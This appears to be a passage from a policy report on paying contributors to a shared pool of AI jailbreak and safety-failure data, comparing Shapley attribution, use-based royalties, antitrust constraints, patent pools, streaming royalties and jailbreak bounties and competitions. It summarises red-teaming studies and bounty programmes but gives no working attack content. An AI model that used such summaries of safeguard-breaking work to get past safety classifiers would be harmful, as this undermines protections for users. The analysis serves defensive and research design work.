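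Simply adding the ten transcripts to the list wouldn't help C much under a rule like the one Keating and colleagues tested. Even if C's transcripts ranked first for every response, they would fill only ten of the 1,000 paid places, so C would get at most one cent of each dollar.

If the lab is contributor A and the operator treats the variations as A's own data, A in effect counts as a second finder of the rare failure. A then gets $50, B $30 and C $20, the same as if A had resubmitted C's records under its own name.

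Giving C all the credit could be unfair to the lab, which may have spent a lot on generating and checking the variations. One way to divide the credit is to calculate Shapley values with the lab's generating system as another player. If ten transcripts are enough by themselves, as the three-contributor example assumes, the system adds nothing and C keeps the full $40. If the transcripts are useless until the lab expands them, both are necessary, so C and the lab get $20 each.

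The influence of a contribution gets harder to trace with each new model. A lab might train one model on C's records and use it to write the safety data for the next. The second model could resist C's attack even though neither C's transcripts nor any direct variation of them appears in its training data. At that point, agreeing on payments for a fixed number of years would probably be simpler than continuing to trace the influence.

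A lab could also lower what it owes by using C's records only to train a classifier that blocks the attack, because an operator that examines only the language model would find no influence from those records. The operator would have to test the whole system, once with the classifier trained on C's records and once without them. A pool that charged for fine-tuning but not for classifiers would also encourage labs to use classifiers, even where fine-tuning gave better protection.

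The Forum also allows members to use shared information for internal policies and incident-response plans, which don't involve training a model. After reading C's report, a lab might delay a release or restrict access to a biology tool. That could prevent more harm than fine-tuning would, but it would leave no gradient to measure. The operator could ask labs to declare such uses, but raising a lab's bill for each declaration would give labs a reason not to. Charging a fee for each record a lab receives, however the lab uses it, would avoid this problem.

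A lab might also claim that it already knew about the failure. This will often be true, and a lab that has already fixed the problem gains little from C's report. To make such claims easier to check, each lab could give the operator dated digital fingerprints of its own findings before it opens a new batch from the pool. The operator would learn what the lab had found only if the lab later claimed to have found it first.

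### What an auditor would have to see

To check a bill that depends on use, an auditor would need at least:

- the weights (the numbers that training sets) of the model that the lab actually deploys, and a way to confirm that they are the right ones;
- the training data, including the lab's own safety records, because C's contribution depends on what else the model learned from;
- logs of every stage of training, with the order of the data, the settings and saved copies of the model along the way;
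- data lineage, meaning a history of which pool records the lab used to produce each synthetic example, classifier or test.

The attributor in Keating and colleagues' study has the first two, but the manipulation still works because it breaks no rule. Anyone reading the training logs would see that the developer had unlearned the free books, but not why, and the developer could defend the extra fine-tuning as an attempt to learn more from the authors.

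Lineage is the hardest item to verify because the lab writes it. An auditor can check the links that a lab reports but can't easily find the ones it leaves out. The auditor could search the training data for close paraphrases of pool records. The operator could also give each lab copies of the records with slightly different, harmless details, then look for those details in the lab's synthetic data, although a lab that rewrote the records thoroughly would erase them.

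Labs have several reasons to refuse such an audit. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The logs would reveal a lab's training methods to an operator that its competitors help fund, and the data may include private conversations with users.

Disclosure could also expose a lab to much larger bills than the pool's. Wührl and colleagues trace creators' protests to developers' failure to disclose their training data, which keeps creators from exercising their rights. If a lab listed all its training data to settle a modest payment for safety data, that list could become evidence in a copyright case. Large companies also have far more legal resources than individuals, so an outside researcher who disputed a lab's figures would be in a weak position.

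The auditor could address some of these worries by working on the lab's own computers and taking away only the payment figures. The pool could also set a default fee for labs that refuse an audit. If the fee were higher than most honest bills, a lab would have to decide whether secrecy was worth the extra money.

### Rival labs that agree on a price

Even an honest calculation could cause legal trouble if the labs agree on it together. The Forum's six members are competitors, but in a paid pool they would all buy from the same outside researchers. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors on the prices they pay as well as the prices they charge. In 1948, for example, the Supreme Court let California beet growers sue sugar refiners that had allegedly agreed to pay a uniform price for beets.

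In the earlier example, a failure costs $50,000 to find and saves each of six labs $20,000. If an independent researcher finds it and the labs agree to pay no more than $5,000 each, the researcher gets at most $30,000 and loses at least $20,000. The labs would save money on failures already found, but researchers would stop looking for ones that are expensive to find.

Joint payment could also raise what the researcher receives. Without any agreement, each lab may wait for another to pay, and the researcher may get nothing. If the six labs each put $10,000 into a fund, the researcher and every lab make a profit of $10,000 each. An antitrust authority would presumably want to know whether an agreement raises payments that would otherwise be too low or holds down payments that would otherwise be higher.

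The labs could reduce the risk by letting an independent operator set the amounts, keeping each lab's right to pay more, and leaving researchers free to sell outside the pool. Billing each lab separately, based on its own benefit, would also look less like a common price. But the labs would still have to be careful about setting the value function together, because the weight they give to each kind of failure largely determines what a researcher earns.

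The labs probably couldn't defend a fixed price on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) survey cited the case and thought the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit.

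### The slowdown lawsuit and the missing guidance

The current legal fight over cooperation between AI labs is about slowing development. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

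The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). It dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

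A pool of jailbreaks doesn't require anyone to delay a product, so the lawsuit has little direct bearing on it. But the lawsuit could still make labs more cautious about announcing any joint plan, including a published formula for paying researchers.

The Chamber's November survey was also about slowing or coordinating releases, and did not cover data sharing or prices. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but would have welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law, while another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A review letter would suit a paid pool quite well, because the labs could submit the payment rule before anyone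 used it.

There is little official guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover. The FTC listed joint licensing and data sharing as possible topics, and a paid pool could involve both. The agencies were still working on the new guidance in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the guidance should address. In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

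Opinions differ on how much this uncertainty matters. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public. An analysis of the exercise, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, suggests that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked the agencies for a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a category of conduct that they would agree not to challenge. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives the companies more room than the debate suggests. The Forum's exchange partly supports Miller's view. Its members have shared safety information since 2025 under legal arrangements that the Forum designed to comply with antitrust law, but they have not had to agree on what any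 of the information is worth.

Congress has considered a narrower exemption that would fit such an exchange. Claims Journal describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. In September, Claims Journal rated the chances of any such proposal passing by the end of the year as slim. Even if one did pass, an exemption for sharing information might let the labs share C's ten records without protecting an agreement among them to pay $40 for those records.

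## Do royalties based on use reward volume over rare failures?

With a royalty, the labs wouldn't have to agree in advance on a price for C's ten records. The operator would collect money over time and pay contributors according to how much the labs use their data. Glinsky and Sokolsky (2024), in *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI*, argue for paying artists this way when developers train image generators on their work. A buyer who pays once, before training, doesn't know which data will be in demand. Glinsky and Sokolsky suggest that 1 per cent of the data might account for all of the output.

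Jailbreaks are similarly uncertain. One that looks obscure in March may be widespread by June, and a royalty would rise as it spread. But most royalties would pay almost nothing to someone who found an important failure that never became common.

### What counts as use

An operator could count at least four things:

- downloads, or how many of a contributor's records the labs take from the pool;
- training samples, or how often a lab's training run draws each record;
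- safeguard triggers, or how often a safeguard blocks a request that matches a record;
- credited outputs, or how much an attribution method credits a contributor's data for the model's responses.

Suppose one lab downloads the whole pool in the three-contributor example, trains on it, and blocks a million attacks over the next year. Of these attacks, 999,000 belong to the common family and 1,000 exploit the rare failure. Here is how $100 in royalties would be divided:

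| What the operator counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | $90.00 | $9.90 | $0.10 |
| Training samples, every record equally often | $90.00 | $9.90 | $0.10 |
| Training samples, both failures equally often | $45.05 | $4.95 | $50.00 |
| Triggers, matched to the most similar record | $90.00 | $9.90 | $0.10 |
| Credited outputs, divided by Shapley value | $49.95 | $49.95 | $0.10 |

The trigger row assumes that A's and B's records are equally likely to be the closest match. C gets 10 cents for downloads because it supplied ten of the 10,000 records, and 10 cents for triggers because 1,000 of the million attacks exploited the rare failure in its records. The two amounts are equal only by coincidence, and if attackers had exploited that failure ten times instead of 1,000, C's trigger royalty would be a tenth of a cent. With 1,000 rare triggers, C would again need a weight of 666 to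 reach $40.

C earns well only when the lab trains on both failures equally often. The lab would then repeat each of C's records 999 times as often as each of the others. That may be good training, but the lab would be setting C's pay when it chose its training schedule.

### The Shapley royalty

The best-developed royalty design comes from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. It pays copyright owners for each output a model generates. The value of a group of owners S is how much their data raises the probability of that output:

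$$v(S;x)=\log\frac{p_S(x\mid Q)}{p_\varnothing(x\mid Q)}$$

Here x is the output, Q is the prompt, p_S is the probability under a model trained with the group's data, and p_∅ is the probability under a base model without any of the owners' data. The operator calculates each owner's Shapley value φ from these scores, replaces negative values with zero, and turns the rest into shares:

$$r_i(x)=\frac{\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(\phi_j,0)}$$

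If a user pays a dollar for an image and one painter's share is 0.7, the painter gets 70 cents, less whatever the developer keeps.

Wang and colleagues tested this on paintings, logos and text. For the paintings, they fine-tuned an image generator on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style an image resembled got the highest share of the credit, and when a prompt called for a blend of styles, the artists it named shared the credit. For text, they treated five collections as if each had a separate owner and fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on different combinations. Medical abstracts got the most credit for a new medical abstract, followed by full medical papers. The proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

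These tests show that the method can identify the obviously relevant source, but they can't show that the amounts are right, because nobody knows Monet's correct share of a blended painting.

In a safety pool, the formula would credit C when the model refuses an attack that it would have answered without C's records. The formula gives extra credit for correcting a serious weakness, but the conversion to shares removes that extra credit. Suppose the base model refuses half of the common attacks and 1 per cent of the rare ones, and training raises both figures to 99 per cent. If every refusal counts as the same output, the common records roughly double the probability of refusing a common attack, while C's records multiply the probability of refusing a rare one by 99. On the logarithmic scale, each rare refusal is worth 6.7 times as much as a common one. If the operator paid by those raw scores,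 C would get 67 cents. But each output's shares add up to one, so every refusal has the same total weight, and C gets 10 cents.

The shares also cause trouble when an output has nothing to do with the pool. When the image generator was asked for Coca-Cola or DHL logos, which none of the owners had supplied, the credit was divided almost equally among the owners. Wang and colleagues consider this sensible, but most of what a chatbot writes has nothing to do with jailbreaks. If a lab paid royalties on all of it and divided the credit equally, A, B and C would each get about $33, and A could raise its total to $50 by opening a second account. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit royalties to outputs that the pool had measurably changed.

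Wang and colleagues suggest saving computation by calculating the shares for a random sample of outputs, then multiplying each owner's average share by total income. A sample of 100 refusals would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the rare failure, leaving C with nothing. The shortcut also assumes that an output's price is unrelated to who gets the credit. That is reasonable when every image costs the same, but if the price is based on the harm prevented, the outputs credited to C are worth far more than the rest.

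The same calculation can also set the developer's share. Wang and colleagues add the developer as a player without whom the data earns nothing. In the three-contributor example, the developer would keep $60, C would get $20, and A and B would get $10 each. The developer and C split the $40 for the rare failure equally because both are necessary. The developer keeps $40 of the $60 for the common family because it needs only one of A and B.

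Wang and colleagues expect the design to work best with a few owners who each contribute data that makes a real difference to the model. They warn that very small sources would get minimal and possibly noisy royalties. C, with ten records, would be in that position.

### What followed the proposal

Wang and colleagues left splitting and copying as open problems. Lee and colleagues adapted the royalty to their faithful value, which removes the gain from splitting, but they still describe stopping copying as well as splitting as an open challenge. *AME* (2026) extends Shapley revenue sharing for image generation beyond the people who supply training images to include those who supply the base model and the fine-tuning.

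At least one company has begun to use the idea. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Index, a scheme from Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents. Index is meant to pay publishers and other sources when agents use their work, based on an estimate of each source's Shapley value. This should be easier than paying for training data, because a search engine can record which sources it gave the agent for each task.

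Anagnostides and colleagues also studied what happens when contributors can decide whether to take part. The operator divides a fixed budget among those who join, but only the contributors know their own costs. Under Shapley payments, there may be no stable pool, meaning one that nobody could gain by joining or leaving. A rule based on leave-one-out values always has a stable pool if the data gives diminishing returns and every contributor's cost is below the budget.

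As before, if A and B each spend $25 collecting their records, Shapley payments keep both in the pool and $25 is wasted. The leave-one-out rule would pay neither of them while both took part. If B left, A would get $60 and B would have no reason to return. C would get $40 throughout. So some of the waste comes from the payment rule, although avoiding it would require A and B to find out about each other, which may be difficult in a confidential pool.

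### When protection lowers the royalty

A more basic problem is that a good safeguard can reduce the use it gets paid for. Suppose C's records make the rare attack fail every time. Attackers notice and stop trying, so the number of triggers falls from 1,000 in the first year to ten in the second. C's royalty falls from 10 cents to a tenth of a cent, although its records still make the attack fail. If the records had stopped only half of the attempts, attackers might have kept trying, and C would have earned more.

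Fixing the failure by fine-tuning the model can make the contribution's use even harder to see. A classifier can leave a log entry when it blocks an attack, but a fine-tuned model's refusal looks ordinary in the log, and only an attribution method could trace it to C.

A trigger count can also reward mistakes. Suppose a lab handles ten billion harmless requests a year, and a classifier trained on A's records wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of them. That would be a million false triggers, as many as the real attacks in the example. If the operator counted them, C's payment would fall from 10 cents to 5 cents, and A would earn more for errors that make the product worse.

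Under a royalty based on the number of blocks, an improvement to one real safeguard would have counted as a drop in use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a small classifier that the security company Sangfor runs in front of its customers' language models. In a test, an update cut the share of harmless role-play requests it blocked from 67 per cent to less than 2 per cent, while it still caught about 98 per cent of the harmful ones.

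The operator could avoid these problems by testing the safeguard with and without C's records. But that would no longer be a royalty on observed use, and C's pay would again depend on the test.

### Is rare data worth more?

Paying C 10 cents is unfair only if its records are worth more than their share of use. There is some theoretical support for this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), in which Vitaly Feldman considers data made up of many small subpopulations, such as unusual views of an animal. Many of them appear only once in the training set. A model can't tell whether such an example is a meaningless oddity or the only sample of something it will meet again, and ignoring it has a cost:

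$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times\text{expected number of one-off examples missed}$$

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training. When the distribution has a long tail, τ₁ is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are each the only one from their subpopulation, a model that gets all 2,000 wrong would have an error rate roughly 20 percentage points higher than necessary.

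Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for this effect in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, to estimate how much individual training images affected accuracy on individual test images. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, they found 964 that the models had memorised and that strongly affected accuracy on at least one test image. Removing these lowered overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 images at random.

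On that measure, the 964 images were worth about 11 times as much as the average image. This is good evidence against paying the same for every record, but 11 is far below the weight of 666 that C would need. Feldman's theory doesn't support that weight either. It counts every mistake equally, so 2,000 one-off examples matter together, but each is worth only about a hundredth of a percentage point. C's claim to $40 depends on the severity of its failure, which these studies don't measure.

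### How few examples a safeguard needs

Safety experiments give more direct evidence that a small number of records can be enough. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models protected by an input classifier. They took one successful example of each strategy and had another model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the classifier on the imitations and harmless conversations.

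The success rate of attacks that used the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For unseen variants, such as messages in Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

This supports the assumption that C's ten records could cover a whole failure, at least for known jailbreak strategies like these. Peng and colleagues warn that a quick response may not be enough if a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage, which may be true of C's failure. Their method would also hide C's contribution from an operator that counts training samples, because one original alongside 1,000 imitations would make up 0.1 per cent of the examples of that attack.

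Ming and colleagues show that a similar process works in a commercial product. For each new threat, staff collect at least 30 examples, language models expand them into about 4,000 training records, and the classifier trains on the most useful ones. An update takes 16 to 24 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for six of these threats, in the order Sangfor added them.

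| New threat | Original classifier | After updates for earlier threats | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

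Records of other threats helped only a little. Training on five other new threats raised the classifier's score by about 11 points. The team then added records of the mathematical-symbols threat itself, which raised the score by another 28. If a shared pool works the same way, more records from A and B wouldn't replace C's.

However, a record of a new jailbreak may add very little if it puts a familiar request in unfamiliar words. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that rejected 96.44 per cent of attacks after training only on plainly worded harmful requests. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this to just 96.58 per cent.

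The two results can both be true, because Ming and colleagues studied threats that had already got past a working classifier. Before paying C, an operator could check whether the attack gets past its existing safeguards. If the safeguards stop the attack, C's records are worth little, however rare the attack is. If they fail because they have never covered that kind of harm, ten records could be worth more than A's 9,000.

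A failure that appeared only ten times could also go unnoticed unless a person reported it. Besides relying on staff, Sangfor's system looks for unfamiliar topics in customer traffic, but it flags a group of similar conversations only if the group has at least 30.

### Where volume helps

Volume has value, especially when a lab has very little data. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* compares training sets of 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts, drawn from 1,494 prompts in 32 research papers. On one set of 2,000 test attacks, a model trained on 50 random prompts refused 125, and one trained on 100 random prompts refused 461. Choosing the 100 prompts for variety, as measured inside the model, raised the number to 498. Doubling the number of prompts helped much more than choosing them for variety, although the model often represented prompts from different papers in similar ways.

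The benefit seems to level off in larger collections. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 80,000 examples that teach a model to draft an answer and check its safety before replying. Training on a random 500 gave results comparable to training on the full set. They went through the small set 15 times and the full set twice, for totals of 7,500 and about 161,000 training samples. If a lab paid a fixed price each time it trained on an example, using the smaller set would cut its bill by 95 per cent.

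Variety still seemed to help. The full set, which included jailbreaks from three additional methods, protected better against unfamiliar attacks than 63,000 examples from a single collection. But it was also larger, so Cao and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to variety.

Variations of a known attack are useful too. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on their single examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 per cent when they added 1,000 imitations per strategy. But language models can produce these variations cheaply. Sangfor's system writes 4,000 records in about five hours, so a pool has little reason to pay A a high price for 9,000 variations.

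Generated records are less useful where the models that write them are weak. Sangfor's system failed to handle only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The generating models wrote the language poorly, and two attempts failed before staff took over. A contributor with thousands of genuine prompts in that language would have data that the lab couldn't easily generate itself.

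Rewarding volume may make the most sense for harmless records. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic conversations, with large pools of harmless text to keep them from blocking too much. A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), suggests that data closer to real traffic could improve them. In Sangfor's gambling update, the classifier blocked 8.8 per cent of harmless requests after training only on the new records that were difficult for the old version. Adding some easy records reduced this to 1.5 per cent.

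A trigger royalty would pay nothing for that improvement, because a harmless record helps by keeping the safeguard from triggering. The contributor of harmless records would have the same problem as C.

### Patent pools

For decades, patent pools have faced the problem of how to pay for contributions that are few but valuable. Products such as video players may need patents from dozens of companies. A pool licenses the patents together and divides the income among the owners, often by the number each contributed.

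In *To Join or Not to Join* (2011), Anne Layne-Farrar and Josh Lerner studied which companies join patent pools. Most of the pools had attracted only about a third of the eligible companies. Their results suggest that dividing income by patent count may deter the owners of the most valuable patents. Suppose a pool of 100 patents earns $10 million a year, so each patent brings its owner $100,000. A company with one patent that could earn $1 million a year on its own would do better to stay out.

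A patent owner can refuse to join a patent pool and still charge every manufacturer that uses the invention. C has no such right over a jailbreak, so staying out would be harder. Once a lab has seen the record, it can fix the failure without paying again, and someone else may find the same failure at any time. C is therefore more likely to stop looking for failures than to hold out for a better price.

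Counting is also easier to defend for patents than for jailbreaks. If a product really needs all 100 patents, the Shapley value divides the money equally among them, just as counting does. But in a safety pool, the labs could do without nearly all of A's records.

### Music streaming

Streaming services mostly pay by plays, dividing a share of their revenue according to each track's share of all listening. This protects them from one kind of padding, since uploading a million songs earns nothing if nobody listens. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. If Deezer paid by the upload, around half of the money could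 go to these tracks.

But paying by plays gives people a reason to fake them. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collect more than $10 million in royalties.

A contributor to a safety pool could do the same by sending its own jailbreaks to the labs' models. If the annual pot were $1 million, C's 1,000 triggers would earn $1,000. C could raise that to about $10,900 by sending another 10,000 prompts. The labs might spot the accounts and ban them, but they would have to tell C's prompts from real attacks, and a careful contributor would spread the prompts over many accounts.

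Some defences used in streaming would hurt C. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. A similar minimum for triggers would save the operator thousands of tiny payments, but a failure that attackers tried 900 times would earn nothing.

A payment system that SoundCloud introduced in 2021 could also help. It divides each listener's money only among the artists that listener plays, so heavy listeners don't decide where everyone else's money goes. Suppose two labs each pay $50 into a safety pool. One lab's general chatbot accounts for 998,000 of the million triggers, all from the common family. The other lab's biology tool accounts for the remaining 2,000, half of them from the rare failure. If the operator divides each lab's payment separately, C gets half of the biology lab's money, or $25, instead of 10 cents. This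 works only if the smaller lab pays a substantial fee. If fees rose in proportion to triggers, C would again get 10 cents.

The labs could also pay a single fee for the whole pool, as with a blanket licence. Wührl and colleagues note that such licences may meet some financial aims without detailed attribution, while contributors who want recognition still need to be credited by name. A single fee would settle what the labs owe, but the operator would still have to decide how much to pay C.

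The comparison with music is weakest in equating a triggered safeguard with a played song. People usually play a song because they like it, so a play is reasonable evidence that they value it. Attackers decide which safeguards get triggered, and the labs want the attacks to stop. Each play of a song is also worth about the same, whereas a single successful attack using C's failure could cost $4 million.

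## What other rewards could bring in rare, severe failures?

A royalty pays C only after the labs have used its records, long after C spent money finding them. An operator that wants people to look for rare failures could instead promise a reward beforehand. The most familiar such reward is a bounty, a posted price for the first valid report of a failure, usually set by severity. A bounty needs no data attribution, because the operator only has to check that the failure is real and decide how severe it is.

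### What labs and competitions pay

OpenAI has raised its rewards for dangerous jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but used five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Researchers have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

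The labs' public bounties mostly leave out jailbreaks. OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic asks researchers to report jailbreaks by email, outside its paid programme. Google's AI bounty pays up to $30,000 but excludes problems with generated content, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Ordinary software flaws can earn more. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Pogorelec's (2026) *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

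Competitions attract more people. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level contest in February 2025 with 339 participants. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one passed every level with a clearly universal jailbreak. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes at its public competitions. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, although about three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. Many of those breaks are probably variations on a few tricks, so a competition can give an operator a lot of data like A's.

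### Do higher prices bring in worse failures?

The best evidence comes from software, where higher bounties seem to bring in few extra reports overall. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used more than 3,800 monthly observations of companies' programmes on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. They estimated that raising the bounty by 10 per cent brings in only 1 to 2 per cent more valid reports. But they had no data on severity, so the extra reports could have been trivial or very serious.

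*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) has that data for Google. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. The table compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Elasticity is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid.

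| Flaws reported | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.2 |
| In the most sensitive products | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.2 |
| With an exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Rated high or critical | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

Researchers moved to the products for which Google had raised rewards the most. The share of the flaws they found that were rated critical rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If rewards for jailbreaks work the same way, an operator could use them to direct people towards biology, for example, but shouldn't expect higher rewards alone to make the average finding more severe.

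The jump in the top category is based on only about two dozen flaws, and the elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. Two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same had no significant increase, which makes it more likely that the money caused the change. Wang and colleagues still warn that something else may have contributed.

The higher rewards didn't attract more newcomers each month, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher rewards, while people who come across a flaw by accident mostly don't. Sridhar and Ng cite a similar concentration on HackerOne, where the top 7 per cent of researchers account for nearly 40 per cent of valid reports. A pool that offers a large prize for rare failures may be competing for the time of a few dozen people.

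### Races, spam and disputes

A bounty that pays only the first finder can waste a lot of work. Suppose the prize is $50,000, and five researchers each spend $10,000 on a search that is certain to succeed. Each has a one in five chance of finishing first, so on average they break even. Together they spend $50,000 to find something one of them could have found for $10,000. In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), each researcher also puts in less effort as more people join the race.

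AI makes these races closer. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadline for serious software flaws to 30 days in 2027 because other people are now more likely to find the same flaws.

AI has also led to a flood of poor reports at some programmes. The bounty platform Bugcrowd said its queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks. Heise online's *Due to AI* reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, has suspended payments and now offers only public credit. Others have made reporting harder. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a payment, and Cantina takes a deposit that it refunds if a rejected report was made in good faith.

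Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that such rules burden researchers but not attackers. In their model's main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9 per cent, because attackers find more of the flaws first. The rules save the company money only if reading reports costs more than a certain amount, and that amount is higher for companies with more to lose from a breach. For a pool meant mainly to collect severe failures, this is an argument for refundable deposits set low enough that a good researcher hardly notices them.

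Researchers and reviewers also disagree about severity. Oyama and colleagues mention a case where the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. The reviewers demanded proof that would have required a real attack, and closed the reports without paying. Jailbreaks could cause worse disputes, because a researcher who gets a model to give a recipe for a nerve agent can't safely prove that it works. An operator could have independent chemists judge the response, but their estimates of the resulting harm would still vary widely.

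### Rival buyers and unrewarded work

The pool may not be the only buyer. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy software flaws to resell, tend to offer far more than bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that legal programmes will absorb more of the common flaws as AI makes them cheaper to find, while private offensive buyers stay in the market. Google has already adjusted its prices. SecurityWeek reports that rewards for individual flaws may fall, but a complete attack on the Chrome browser still earns up to $250,000.

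An operator probably can't outbid other buyers for every severe failure. In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne describes a model of the market for undisclosed flaws, developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard. The model suggests that defenders can use up attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently by rewarding tools that help find flaws. A safety pool could pay for a program that searches for a whole class of jailbreaks and that every lab could run on its own models.

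Bounties also pay nothing for much of the routine work that makes a safeguard reliable. Anthropic gives one reward for all the flaws that come from a single underlying problem. That would stop A from charging for 9,000 variations, but it also means nobody is paid to check whether a fix works in French or to collect harmless requests that the fix wrongly blocks. Bounties don't pay for near misses either, although one security executive told Muncaster that these would be the most valuable thing for companies to share through SAFE.

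### Paying for the search

Even skilled searchers sometimes find nothing. In an early test of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. A rule that paid only for universal jailbreaks would have paid them nothing, even though their failure to find one was good evidence that the safeguard was strong.

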